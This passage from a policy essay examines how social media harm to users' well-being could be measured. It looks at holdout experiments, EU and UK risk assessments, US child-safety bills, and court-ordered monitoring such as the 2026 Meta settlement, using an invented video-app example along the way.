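| Adults | 19.4% | 19.1% | −0.3 |

Users show no change on average, but the rise among teenagers exceeds the two-point limit and is far too large to be due to chance. Across the whole app, about 180,000 more teenagers would have a score that a clinician would want to follow up.

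The evaluators report a breach. The company could easily restore the January version, which is still running on the holdout's phones, but that would also remove dozens of harmless improvements, so it would much rather find the change that caused the breach. The playback team has kept its own holdout of users who received every change except that team's. Teenagers in this group score 3 or more only 25% of the time, the same as in the universal holdout, which makes autoplay the most likely cause. The company switches autoplay off for teenagers, and the evaluators check the following quarter whether the gap has closed. Lubin and Gilbert's steps for tracking repairs seem to allow this narrower remedy, with a full rollback in reserve.

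### How much harm is too much

In the example, an expert panel announced the limits. Lubin and Gilbert give no figures. They require whoever defines the measures to set the size of effect that triggers intervention, and they insist that companies not choose the measures. The criteria should come from "legitimate sources that clearly reflect the will of affected publics", such as a legislature that has decided to protect children's mental health. They set the standard for harm high enough that they expect most products to pass easily.

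That does more to settle who decides than how large a rise is acceptable. Among 60 million people, a rise of half a percentage point puts 300,000 more above the cut-off, though many of them may have moved by only one point on a six-point scale. Statisticians can estimate the rise, but they cannot decide whether people's enjoyment of the product justifies it.

The panel also has to decide who must prove their case when the result is uncertain. The margin of error on the teenagers' result is about 1.6 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.6 points, and the limit was two. The company has breached the limit if the evaluators go by the best estimate, but not if they must first be confident that the true figure is above two. A rule closer to drug law would require the company to show that the true figure is below two, which it could not do. Lubin and Gilbert do not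 choose among these rules, but in this quarter the choice determines whether autoplay stays on.

More measures and more groups also produce more false alarms. If the evaluators make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding harm, a harmless product would fail at least one about 40% of the time. The panel could demand stronger evidence for each comparison, but it would then be more likely to miss real harms. The proposal does not specify a correction.

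### When most users gain and a few lose

A good average could hide a badly affected minority. Lubin and Gilbert address this by applying their measures to groups, and they would survey extra people from groups at particular risk to make the results reliable. In the invented quarter, the teenagers were noticed only because of this approach.

The company might still object that it had done as much good as harm, because a fall of a third of a percentage point among 54 million adults is also about 180,000 people. The survey could not distinguish so small a gain from chance, but even a real gain might not offset the harm to teenagers. Lubin and Gilbert let a team weigh one change against another but do not say whether it may weigh one group against another. Their general remarks suggest it may not, since they believe platforms can serve different populations without benefiting some at the expense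 of others. That is realistic here, because the company can keep autoplay for adults and remove it for teenagers.

Measuring harm to a group is much less realistic if nobody can identify its members. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may react badly to clips that other viewers find dull, and the company probably doesn't know their history. Evaluators could ask, but that would mean collecting even more sensitive information. Lubin and Gilbert admit that many groups will be impossible to measure. They give the example of violent extremists, who are unlikely to fill in a survey, and leave them to content moderators. For small groups that do answer, they suggest statistical models that improve estimates from a small sample by using data from similar people.

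Heavy users are easier to find. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later version designed for companies under court supervision, proposes reporting separately on the 1% and the 0.1% of users who spend the most time on the platform. But the top 0.1% of the hypothetical holdout is 600 people, and if one in ten replied, the evaluators would have 60 answers.

### What a holdout can miss

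Here too, the assessments can miss gradual harm if the company picks a new holdout every quarter. The share of users with high depression scores could rise by 0.9 percentage points each quarter, and the platform could pass all four assessments even though the share ended the year 3.6 points higher. Keeping the same holdout all year would reveal the full increase. Later proposals use longer holdouts. Lubin and colleagues suggest six or twelve months, with exemptions for changes that would be unethical to withhold, while the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* and Chapman, Cooper and colleagues' *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) both call for at least twelve. Evaluators can still carry out the original plan's monthly or quarterly assessments by surveying the same holdout repeatedly.

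A harder problem is that people in the holdout still interact with users who get the updates. They see any hostile posts that the updates encourage, so the comparison understates the damage. Small trials of a new feed have the same problem. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which reports a six-month experiment with rearranged feeds, makes the same point about benefits. The researchers expected larger effects if a platform adopted their changes for everyone, because less polarised people share less polarising material and creators adjust what they make.

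Social trust is probably the measure most exposed to this problem, because it depends heavily on how other people behave. A universal holdout might show no difference in trust even if trust were falling across the country. Platforms could address this by comparing entire towns or regions, some with the updates and some without. This is practical because platforms already launch features in selected places. But there are far fewer towns than users, so chance differences between towns would make the results less precise.

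Surveys inside the app would also miss anyone who had left. If autoplay made some teenagers so miserable that they deleted the app, the remaining users would look healthier as a group, and the company might even appear to have improved their mood. Evaluators would need to contact everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who had quit, but the proposal does not explain how they would do this.

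Finally, a pass may mean only that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect harm. Depression has many causes outside any app, and a few weeks of a slightly different feed may not change a PHQ-2 score even if years of it would. Lubin and colleagues concede much of this in the 2025 version, where they leave long-term health measures to outside surveys and rely on intermediate indicators in the company's experiments. These indicators make the tests more sensitive, but a limit on an indicator protects health only if the indicator predicts it.

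### Getting companies to measure

Lubin and Gilbert wrote their plan so that companies could adopt it without waiting for a law, and they hoped some would. In an earlier poster, *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems* (2022), they argued that any new federal agency should wait until data tied structural harms to specific design decisions. But companies may not produce that data voluntarily. According to Chapman and colleagues, companies are ending research into the harms of their products because plaintiffs use it against them in court. A firm that adds a depression questionnaire to its A/B tests may give plaintiffs strong evidence against it.

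In *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (2023), Lubin called access to the results of experiments that companies already run a "simple, powerful step". Thorburn and colleagues agree that the results would be valuable, but warn that a company forced to publish everything it learns about its effects on society may decide to learn less. Someone outside the company therefore needs the power to start an experiment. Thorburn and colleagues suggest that a scientific body such as the US National Science Foundation could choose which experiments to run, research funders or the platforms could pay, and outside researchers could design the tests with employees who know the company's systems. Compelling a platform to change its ranking, even temporarily, might violate the First Amendment, so they think a direct legal requirement may be possible only outside the United States.

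## Duties already in law: risk assessments, audits and warning labels

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to write their own yearly assessment of the risks their products pose to users, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay an independent auditor to check their work. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that carries out these duties badly. The DSA does not require companies to run experiments to find out how their products affect users.

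The case for this arrangement resembles the one for hazard analysis in a peanut butter factory: the company knows its product better than any official could, and it can look for dangers that lawmakers did not anticipate. No agency has to approve each change or pick one measure of well-being for every service. A written assessment can also cover effects that are hard to detect with an A/B test, such as damage to an election. The audit and the threat of a fine are supposed to keep the company from assessing itself too leniently.

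### How the European duty works

The duty depends on a platform's size. A platform counts as very large if it averages more than 45 million active users in the EU over six months (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023, *Auditing Recommender Systems*). The invented video app, with 60 million monthly users, would qualify only if more than three-quarters of them lived in the EU.

Once a year, the company must identify the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of its service. The Act lists four groups. The first three are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and free expression, and harm to elections, public debate or public security. The fourth includes gender-based violence, threats to public health, harm to minors, and serious damage to a person's physical or mental well-being. The company must judge how severe and how likely each risk is, and consider how its recommender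 system contributes to it.

A company must also carry out an assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. This is the closest the Act comes to premarket approval, although the company does not need the Commission's consent to launch. In France and Spain, TikTok released TikTok Lite in spring 2024, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and that August it made a binding promise to keep the scheme out of the EU.

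After the assessment, a company must mitigate the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The Act's list of possible measures includes testing and adapting the recommender system, so a company could comply by adding questions about sleep or mood to its A/B tests, but it is largely free to choose other measures.

The company hires and pays the auditor, who then gives an opinion on whether the company has met its duties. If the opinion is not wholly positive, the company has a month to set out what it will do about the criticisms, or why it will do nothing. It must publish the assessment, the mitigation measures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, but it may remove confidential passages.

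Outside researchers can ask for data that is public on the site, such as posts and view counts. Since October 2025 they have also been able to apply, through a national regulator, for internal data that would help them study systemic risks, which can include A/B test results. But they can only ask for data the company has. If nobody surveyed a holdout group about depression, for example, researchers cannot get depression scores for that group.

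The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission imposed its first, of €120 million, on X in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. None of the charges concerned well-being.

### What TikTok reported about well-being

TikTok's 2025 assessment describes structural harm quite well but doesn't measure it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how the company deals with "rabbit holes", in which successive recommendations lead a person into an ever narrower stream of similar content. TikTok accepts that its recommendations can do this, and that watching such videos repeatedly may harm people even if every video follows the rules. It also lists long sessions and comparing oneself with others as possible sources of harm, for adults as well as users aged 13 to 17.

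TikTok then assesses rabbit holes in a single category with several other problems, including dangerous online challenges. It rates the category's severity as "Medium-High" and its probability as "Likely", and the overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

It is hard to say what would prove these ratings wrong. The whole category has one set of ratings, so they don't show how TikTok compared the danger to a 14-year-old with the danger to an adult. Isola also found little about how often similar videos follow a first one on a troubling theme, whether they become more extreme, or whether they keep people watching for longer.

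TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending similar videos in a row if their theme could become a problem when repeated. The company does not disclose how much repetition it allows. As evidence that its safeguards lower the risk to medium, it cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the software spaces out videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't show whether users still get many videos on the same theme. TikTok also counts how many people adopted the tools that users operate themselves, which does not show whether the tools helped.

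Isola would judge the safeguards by whether they reduce how often and for how long people receive harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok could presumably calculate this from its logs, and it would be a big improvement. But it would still measure only exposure, so a company could halve the number of long runs of dieting clips without learning whether anyone felt better.

Other companies' assessments have similar gaps. In March 2025, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and other civil society groups reviewed the first round of published reports and complained that the companies focused on what users post and paid too little attention to product design. They also found that the reports contained too little data to judge whether the safeguards worked.

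### What an auditor could test

Shortly after the Act came into force, Meßmer and Degeling warned that a lack of clear methods could allow "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their existing practices look legitimate. The Commission has since adopted rules on how auditors should work, but those rules do not set a measure of well-being.

Their solution is to replace broad categories with specific scenarios. An auditor would first study the platform and decide whom to involve, including people the risk affects. The auditor would then turn "mental well-being" into a testable hypothesis. In their example, the way a social media timeline selects posts exposes a young adult in a personal crisis to too much content about self-harm, and mental health crises among young adults increase as a result. Next, the auditor would choose ways to test the scenario, from automated checks of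 the feed's recommendations to user surveys. The final report would contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit and for readers to compare results across years or platforms.

For the video app, an auditor could ask whether a fifteen-year-old who watches three dieting clips gets more of them over the next week than one who watches three cookery clips. The answer would be a number rather than a rating such as "Medium-High". The last link in the scenario, from what people see to how they feel, is much harder to test. Meßmer and Degeling do not require an experiment, so an auditor could complete most of their procedure and still have to guess at this effect.

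A yearly audit could also miss what happens between audits. Meßmer and Degeling describe how Facebook once gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as much weight as a "like" in its ranking formula. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and users saw fewer problematic posts after Facebook reversed it. An auditor who examined only the current formula after the reversal would have found nothing wrong.

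### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations breach the Digital Services Act. It also preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

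The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users could easily dismiss the time-limit tools and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*). It wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

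A second set of findings, in July, concerned the privacy of children's accounts (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026). The third and latest, on 6 November, concerned rabbit holes. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. It also faults TikTok's assessment of the risk and its efforts to reduce it.

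The Commission wants TikTok to change its ranking formula so that it no longer relies on viewing time to choose videos and gives more weight to users' stated preferences, according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials said they had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". All three sets of findings are preliminary, and the company can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

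The Commission opened a similar investigation into Meta in May 2024, over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour and lead people into rabbit holes. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

Slow enforcement is a weakness. The Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and took almost three years to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes, while TikTok could change its feed every day. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok to argue for clear, binding rules on design. A ban on infinite scroll, for example, would be much easier to enforce than a duty to reduce a risk effectively.

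One disadvantage of uniform rules is that the same change may have a large effect on one platform and little on another. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning' We Are Looking For?* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes a computer model that compared ranking posts by popularity with showing them in chronological order. The choice made a modest difference to the quality of content on Facebook and Twitter, and virtually none on Reddit. On a platform like TikTok, where anything can reach anyone, ranking by popularity reduced the average informativeness of what people saw by 92%. The model covered the spread of information, not mental health. Still, if platforms differ even half that much, there is good reason to make each company examine its own.

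### Britain: children first

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, also makes companies assess their own risks, but it applies to small services as well as large ones. Every service it covers must assess the risk from illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risks to them, including psychological harm. The first assessments of risks to children were due by July 2025. A company must reassess the risks before making any significant change to its service's design.

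The children's assessment has to consider how algorithms spread harmful content and how features such as autoplay affect the time children spend on the service. These requirements would cover much of what went wrong in the hypothetical quarter at the video app. The British Act protects adults less than EU law does, because it contains no general duty to assess effects on their well-being. Ministers had planned to make large platforms address some content that was legal but harmful to adults, but dropped the idea in 2022 after objections about free speech.

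Britain does not require a yearly outside audit either. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, can instead demand information or have an expert examine a particular company. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for a large platform is well above the EU's.

### The bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal duty, but two bills would require yearly outside audits to protect children. The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). On 5 August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the rival Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

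The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) compares the two bills. Details of KOSA's audit come from Legisletter's *S. 1748*, which summarizes the bill as it stood before the committee amended it.

| | KIDS Act (House) | KOSA (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Have reasonable policies to address listed harms to minors | Take reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent and reduce listed harms to minors |
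| Harms covered | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling, and financial deception | The same, plus eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and depression or anxiety linked to compulsive use |
| Yearly outside audit | Whether minors are likely to use the platform, what safeguards it offers, how it handles reports of harm | For platforms with over 10 million US users: similar matters, plus time spent and whether safeguards are effective |

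The main dispute is over KOSA's "duty of care", the requirement in its first row. Senator Marsha Blackburn, its Republican sponsor, calls the House bill "toothless" because it lacks one, while opponents fear the duty would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech. The full Senate had not voted on KOSA by the end of September. Senator Rand Paul then blocked an attempt to pass it, according to *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt to censor the internet* (Ibrahim, 2026), an opinion piece that supports him. Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse unless they are enacted before the new Congress meets in January.

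Under the House bill, an auditor could complete every required item without asking any children how they felt. KOSA comes closer to measuring well-being, because an auditor would have to consider whether the safeguards work. It also targets structural harm more directly, defining a design feature as anything that encourages minors to use a platform more, including infinite scroll and autoplay (U.S. Senate, 2025). But KOSA covers depression and anxiety only if the symptoms are "objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable". A PHQ-2 score is not a diagnosis, so the rise among teenagers in the invented quarter would have been a good reason to investigate but would not have established the harm KOSA describes.

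The KIDS Act could discourage some measurement. It would bar platforms from knowingly conducting market or product-focused research on people under 17, except to improve privacy, security, safety or transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*. A test of whether autoplay reduces teenagers' sleep would seem to qualify for the exception, but a cautious company might decide that surveying teenagers was no longer worth the legal risk. The bill would order federal agencies, rather than platforms, to study the good and bad effects of social media on minors' mental health.

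### A model state law, and warning labels

States could require audits without waiting for Congress. STRIPED, a programme for preventing eating disorders at Harvard's school of public health and Boston Children's Hospital, has promoted a model state law on algorithm risk audits. Independent auditors would examine whether a platform's algorithms expose young people to harm, including eating disorders and other threats to mental health. This suits a feed better than the House bill does, because the auditor would examine the algorithm as well as the safeguards around it. Such an audit can establish fairly quickly what the algorithm recommends to a teenager, but not whether the recommendations do any harm.

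Several states have chosen warning labels instead. US Surgeon General Vivek Murthy promoted the idea in 2024, pointing to the labels on cigarettes. Minnesota's law would make social media companies show a mental health warning when people log in, but a lawsuit had put it on hold as of 1 July 2026 (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that the law would turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*). The state was still defending the law in August (MediaPost, *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate*, 2026).

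A federal judge blocked a similar Colorado law in November 2025. California and New York also passed warning-label laws that year. California's applies to minors and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Warning labels are cheap and quick to introduce, and some parents may find them useful. But while the FDA requires a boxed warning when it has evidence about a particular drug, a general label on social media would look much the same on a platform that had removed autoplay for teenagers as on one that had made autoplay harder to switch off, so it gives a company no reason to make its product safer or to find out whether it is safe.

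### IEEE 7010: a voluntary forerunner

In 2020 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. Its use is voluntary, and no regulator enforces it. It also sets no level of harm at which a product fails.

The procedure is a cycle of five activities. A team first works out who will use the product, who else it might affect, and how it could help or harm them. It then chooses indicators of well-being from twelve areas of life, including life satisfaction, mood, health, work, community and the environment. Next, it plans how to collect the data and collects it. It then analyses the data and uses the results to improve the product. Finally, it repeats the process for as long as the product is in use.

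The video app's team might measure users' sleep, loneliness and life satisfaction before introducing autoplay, and again every few months. This is much closer to continuous assessment than a yearly report, and it tracks how people are doing rather than what the company has done.

A team can follow the whole IEEE 7010 cycle without a comparison group. If teenagers' life satisfaction fell in the six months after autoplay was introduced, the team could not tell whether the cause was autoplay, exams or winter. Asking the same questions of a holdout group without autoplay would fix this, so IEEE 7010 and the experiments that Lubin and Gilbert propose would work better together than either would alone.

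### Can a complete report miss the harm?

A company could satisfy most of these requirements without measuring its effect on anyone. For example, the video app's company could have submitted a European risk assessment at the end of the quarter in which autoplay raised teenagers' depression scores. It would list excessive use among its risks, rate it medium-high, and describe its break reminders and parental controls. It would then report that two million people had switched the reminders on and lower the rating to medium. An auditor would confirm that the reminders existed and that the number was accurate. Every section would be complete, but the assessment would omit the 180,000 additional teenagers with high scores because nobody had surveyed them.

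Defenders of risk assessment can answer that such a report is incomplete, because the law requires effective mitigation and the number of people who have switched on a reminder is not evidence of an effect. The Commission has rejected TikTok's assessments as inadequate on roughly these grounds. The assessments also helped the Commission's case because, according to Martin, it said that TikTok had identified some of the problems in them, so the company could not easily claim that the problems were unforeseen.

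Supporters of these duties could add that a government should not wait for proof of causation before it acts. Few people would want a platform to run a year-long trial before it stopped sending self-harm videos to a child in crisis. Food regulation does not require such trials either, since a peanut butter maker controls *Salmonella* without first running one.

This reply is convincing for severe and obvious dangers but weaker for gradual ones. The peanut butter maker can skip the trial because scientists have established which roasting times and temperatures kill *Salmonella*, so a temperature record is good evidence that the jar is safe. No one has established how many dieting clips in a row a fifteen-year-old can safely watch, or how many minutes of sleep a break reminder saves. Until someone does, a platform's record of its safeguards cannot be equally good evidence of safety.

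Regulators may not need a new statute to ask for better evidence. The DSA already directs companies to test their recommender systems as one way of reducing risk and, in its preamble, to base their assessments on the best available information. If a company keeps a holdout group for commercial reasons, the Commission could argue that an assessment is not diligent unless the company has asked the people in that group about their well-being.

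## Monitoring ordered by a court

An American court can impose requirements on a company that no agency has the power to impose. A judge who finds that a platform broke the law can order the company to repair the damage and can appoint someone to check that it does. A company that fears losing can also accept supervision in a settlement. In 2025, Lubin and colleagues argued that these remedies could introduce continuous assessment while legislation was stalled, and they published a plan for a judge to use.

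Events since then support their view on timing, as litigation has moved faster than legislation. States sued Meta over Instagram and Facebook in October 2023 and had an enforceable agreement by August 2026. Senator Bennet first proposed his digital commission in 2022, but Congress has still not created one.

A settlement also avoids much of the constitutional argument. Courts have temporarily blocked several state laws on social media, including laws that made companies assess privacy risks to children or redesign minors' accounts. A company that agrees to similar measures is unlikely to challenge them. The tobacco companies, for example, accepted marketing restrictions much like some that courts had struck down when states imposed them by law.

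### Tobacco, Juul and opioids

In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states. They agreed to make yearly payments, stop using cartoon characters and billboards in advertising, and publish internal documents that had come out in the lawsuits. In a separate federal case in 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections of their past claims about smoking. They appealed repeatedly, and the corrections first appeared in newspapers and on television in 2017.

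In a 2023 settlement with a group of states, the e-cigarette maker Juul agreed to limit its marketing to young people, limit how much one customer could buy, and check whether shops were selling to minors. The settlement with the largest opioid distributors came closer to continuous monitoring. It required them to send their shipment records to an independent clearinghouse, which could spot a pharmacy that was ordering suspicious amounts from several suppliers.

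These settlements also had serious faults. The tobacco agreement let states spend the money as they liked, and most spent little of it on preventing smoking. Lubin and colleagues cite studies that found the agreement did too little to reduce the harm from tobacco. Critics say the opioid settlement made it harder for pharmacies to get medicines that treat addiction. Some of those medicines are themselves opioids, so a system that looks for large opioid orders can block them too.

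Lubin and colleagues think the way lawyers negotiate settlements makes such mistakes more likely. The parties write the terms, the public and outside experts have few chances to object, and a judge may have little time to review the result. That is why the plan came out before the main trials, when other researchers could still criticise it.

In a platform settlement, a court that wants to reduce the harm from a feed may also have to make the company help find out where the harm comes from. The tobacco settlement did not need this step. By 1998, scientists had followed tens of thousands of smokers for years, compared cancer patients with healthy people, and measured traces of nicotine in lung tissue. They knew what cigarettes did, so the states could go straight to restricting how companies sold them. Researchers know much less about feeds, partly because every user sees a different one and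 the companies hold the records.

### The 2025 abatement plan

Abatement is the legal term for removing a continuing harm. Ten people wrote the plan, including specialists in public health, law and technology. Three of them, including Lubin, had been retained as experts to advise an attorney general in social media litigation, so they had a professional interest in this kind of remedy. The plan is designed for a case about harm to children, with several years of supervision. The monitoring would accompany whatever product changes the judge ordered and show whether they worked.

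Under one part of the plan, the company would keep a universal holdout, as in the 2023 proposal, and add measures of harm to its A/B tests. Most of these measures would be intermediate indicators, such as unwanted contacts, how users feel about their bodies, or lost sleep. The company would also give outside experts a running list of its experiments and their results, and show them the goals it sets for product teams.

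Access to the goals could help the experts understand a company's decisions. Suppose the video app's playback team earns its bonus by raising viewing time, and an experiment shows that autoplay raises viewing time but reduces teenagers' sleep. The experts would see both the result and why the team released autoplay anyway. Lubin and colleagues hope managers will give more weight to harm if they know outsiders will read the results, but the researchers don't expect a company to choose the safest option every time.

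The other part operates outside the company. Researchers would survey large groups of users repeatedly over several years, asking about bad experiences on the company's platform and on its competitors'. They would occasionally ask about depression, anxiety and general well-being too, which may take six months or more to change. If bullying rose on one app and stayed flat on the others, the researchers would have good reason to examine what that app had changed. The public would also get samples of the platform's most popular public posts.

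Both parts would use many of the same questions, so each could serve as a check on the other. The outside researchers could also measure the effect of an update if some of the people they surveyed happened to be in the holdout. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in January 30% of teenagers both in the holdout and outside it say the video app made them lose sleep in the past week. By March, after the release of autoplay, the share is 37% among those with the updated app and 32% in the holdout. The two-point rise in the holdout probably has some other cause, such as exams. Subtracting it from the seven-point rise in the other group leaves five points that researchers can attribute to the updates. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences analysis.

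Finding enough people from the holdout is difficult. If it contains one user in a hundred, a survey of 10,000 teenagers recruited elsewhere would include only about 100 of them, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points. The company would have to help the researchers recruit from the holdout. Lubin and colleagues treat this analysis as optional and conditional on adequate privacy protections.

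Like the 2023 proposal, the plan calls for oversampling, which means surveying extra people from groups at particular risk. These groups would include the heaviest users, users of colour and LGBTQ users, and a court could add others, such as neurodivergent teenagers. Oversampling is much easier outside the holdout, because the top 0.1% of users is 60,000 people across the whole video app but only 600 in the holdout. Evaluators would need to identify these heavy users from their viewing time before an update. Otherwise, an update that made unhappy people watch more would move them into the top group, and that group's health would appear to have worsened even if no individual's health had.

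A research group appointed by the court would run the outside surveys and review the company's data. It would report to the judge about as often as engineers review their own work, typically every six or twelve months, and could alert the judge sooner if the company obstructed it. The settlement or judgment would fund the group. Competition law offers precedents, including the technical committee that helped supervise Microsoft after its 2002 antitrust settlement.

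People would choose whether to join the outside surveys after reading how the researchers planned to use their answers. Users in the company's own experiments would not give such consent, because companies routinely run A/B tests without asking. The plan therefore limits what the researchers can see. They could inspect individual records when they needed to check a result but, as in the 2023 proposal, the records would stay with the company and reports would cover only groups. Lubin and colleagues admit that university ethics boards may have stricter rules than the companies, but do not resolve the conflict.

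Under the 2023 proposal, a company would have to act if harm passed a set limit. This plan has no such limit. The research group reports the result, and the judge decides what to do. This lets the judge fit the response to the case, but a company could spend months arguing over each response.

### The trials of 2026

New Mexico was the first state to win a jury verdict against Meta over child safety, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. In March a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation.

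Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, a legal category that also covers harms to a community such as pollution. On 6 August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. According to PPC Land, $420 million of that is for treatment. The rest will fund other parts of a five-year state-run programme, including mental health screening and education. The judge also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month, restricted their use of AI chatbots, and required warnings on the platforms. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta said it would appeal, as PBS reported.

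The state had also asked for an independent monitor, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The screening programme could find teenagers who need help, but a count of depressed teenagers would not show how many were depressed because of Instagram.

TikTok, Snap, YouTube and Meta settled with a rural Kentucky school district in May, shortly before trial, without disclosing the financial terms (Fortune, 2026). The district had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to address the effects of social media on its students. Its case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what around 1,200 similar cases are worth. A settlement like this may help the district, but it gives other schools and parents no new information about the products.

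The states' own case went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of violating their consumer protection laws, while 29 states said it had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The trial was due to last through October, but Meta settled eight days after it began.

### What Meta agreed to

The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). That makes 51 attorneys general, and California's attorney general gives the same number. Some reports give 52, probably because they include Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

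The court entered the agreement as a consent judgment, a binding order whose terms both sides have accepted. PPC Land reported that it did so on the day of the announcement and that the terms took effect on 27 August. New Mexico's order, by contrast, may be on appeal for years.

Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, and only a parent can remove the limit. It must also block access from midnight to 6 a.m., mute notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Within a year, it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified accuracy. Teenagers can choose a non-personalised chronological feed, but the personalised one remains the default.

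Meta will pay $12 billion whatever happens. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting "substantively equivalent obligations" and making comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). If they do, Meta must also tighten the daily limit and lengthen the night-time block, and the limits on use could last up to ten years instead of five.

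Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules, even though it would owe more money if they did. Presumably it would rather pay more than be the only company whose app locks teenagers out at midnight. The states also have an incentive to pursue the other companies, because a settlement would bring in money from those companies and from Meta. None of these conditions adds any measurement of well-being.

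Under the agreement, Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor will have access to the staff, systems, raw data and internal documents needed to evaluate whether Meta is carrying out the agreement, and can report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

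| | Abatement plan (2025) | Announced terms of the Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | A research group chosen by the court | An auditor chosen jointly by Meta and the states |
| Data access | Experiments, results, product goals, and user records for checking | Staff, systems, raw data and documents, to evaluate the agreed changes |
| Universal holdout | Yes | None |
| Harm measures in A/B tests | Yes | None |
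| Repeated outside surveys of users | Yes | None |
| Comparison with other platforms | Yes | None |
| Separate results for the heaviest users | Yes | None |
| Public reports | Results for groups of users | Non-confidential summaries of the audits |
| If results are bad | The judge decides | Meta must correct a serious weakness |

By this comparison, the states got a monitor with broad access but almost none of the experiments and surveys that the plan called for. The auditor still has some discretion to add them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that the auditor will create or approve the methods and metrics for evaluating the changes. The states also expect checks on whether the features work, not only on whether Meta has switched them on. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big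 Tech Giant Meta* promises regular assessment of both their "implementation and efficacy".

The "efficacy" of the night-time block could mean that it keeps teenagers off Instagram or that it helps them sleep. An auditor could confirm the first from Meta's logs. But a fifteen-year-old who loses Instagram at midnight may open TikTok instead and sleep no more than before, and Meta's records would still show that the block worked perfectly. Detecting this would require asking teenagers about their sleep and their use of other apps, as the plan's outside surveys would do.

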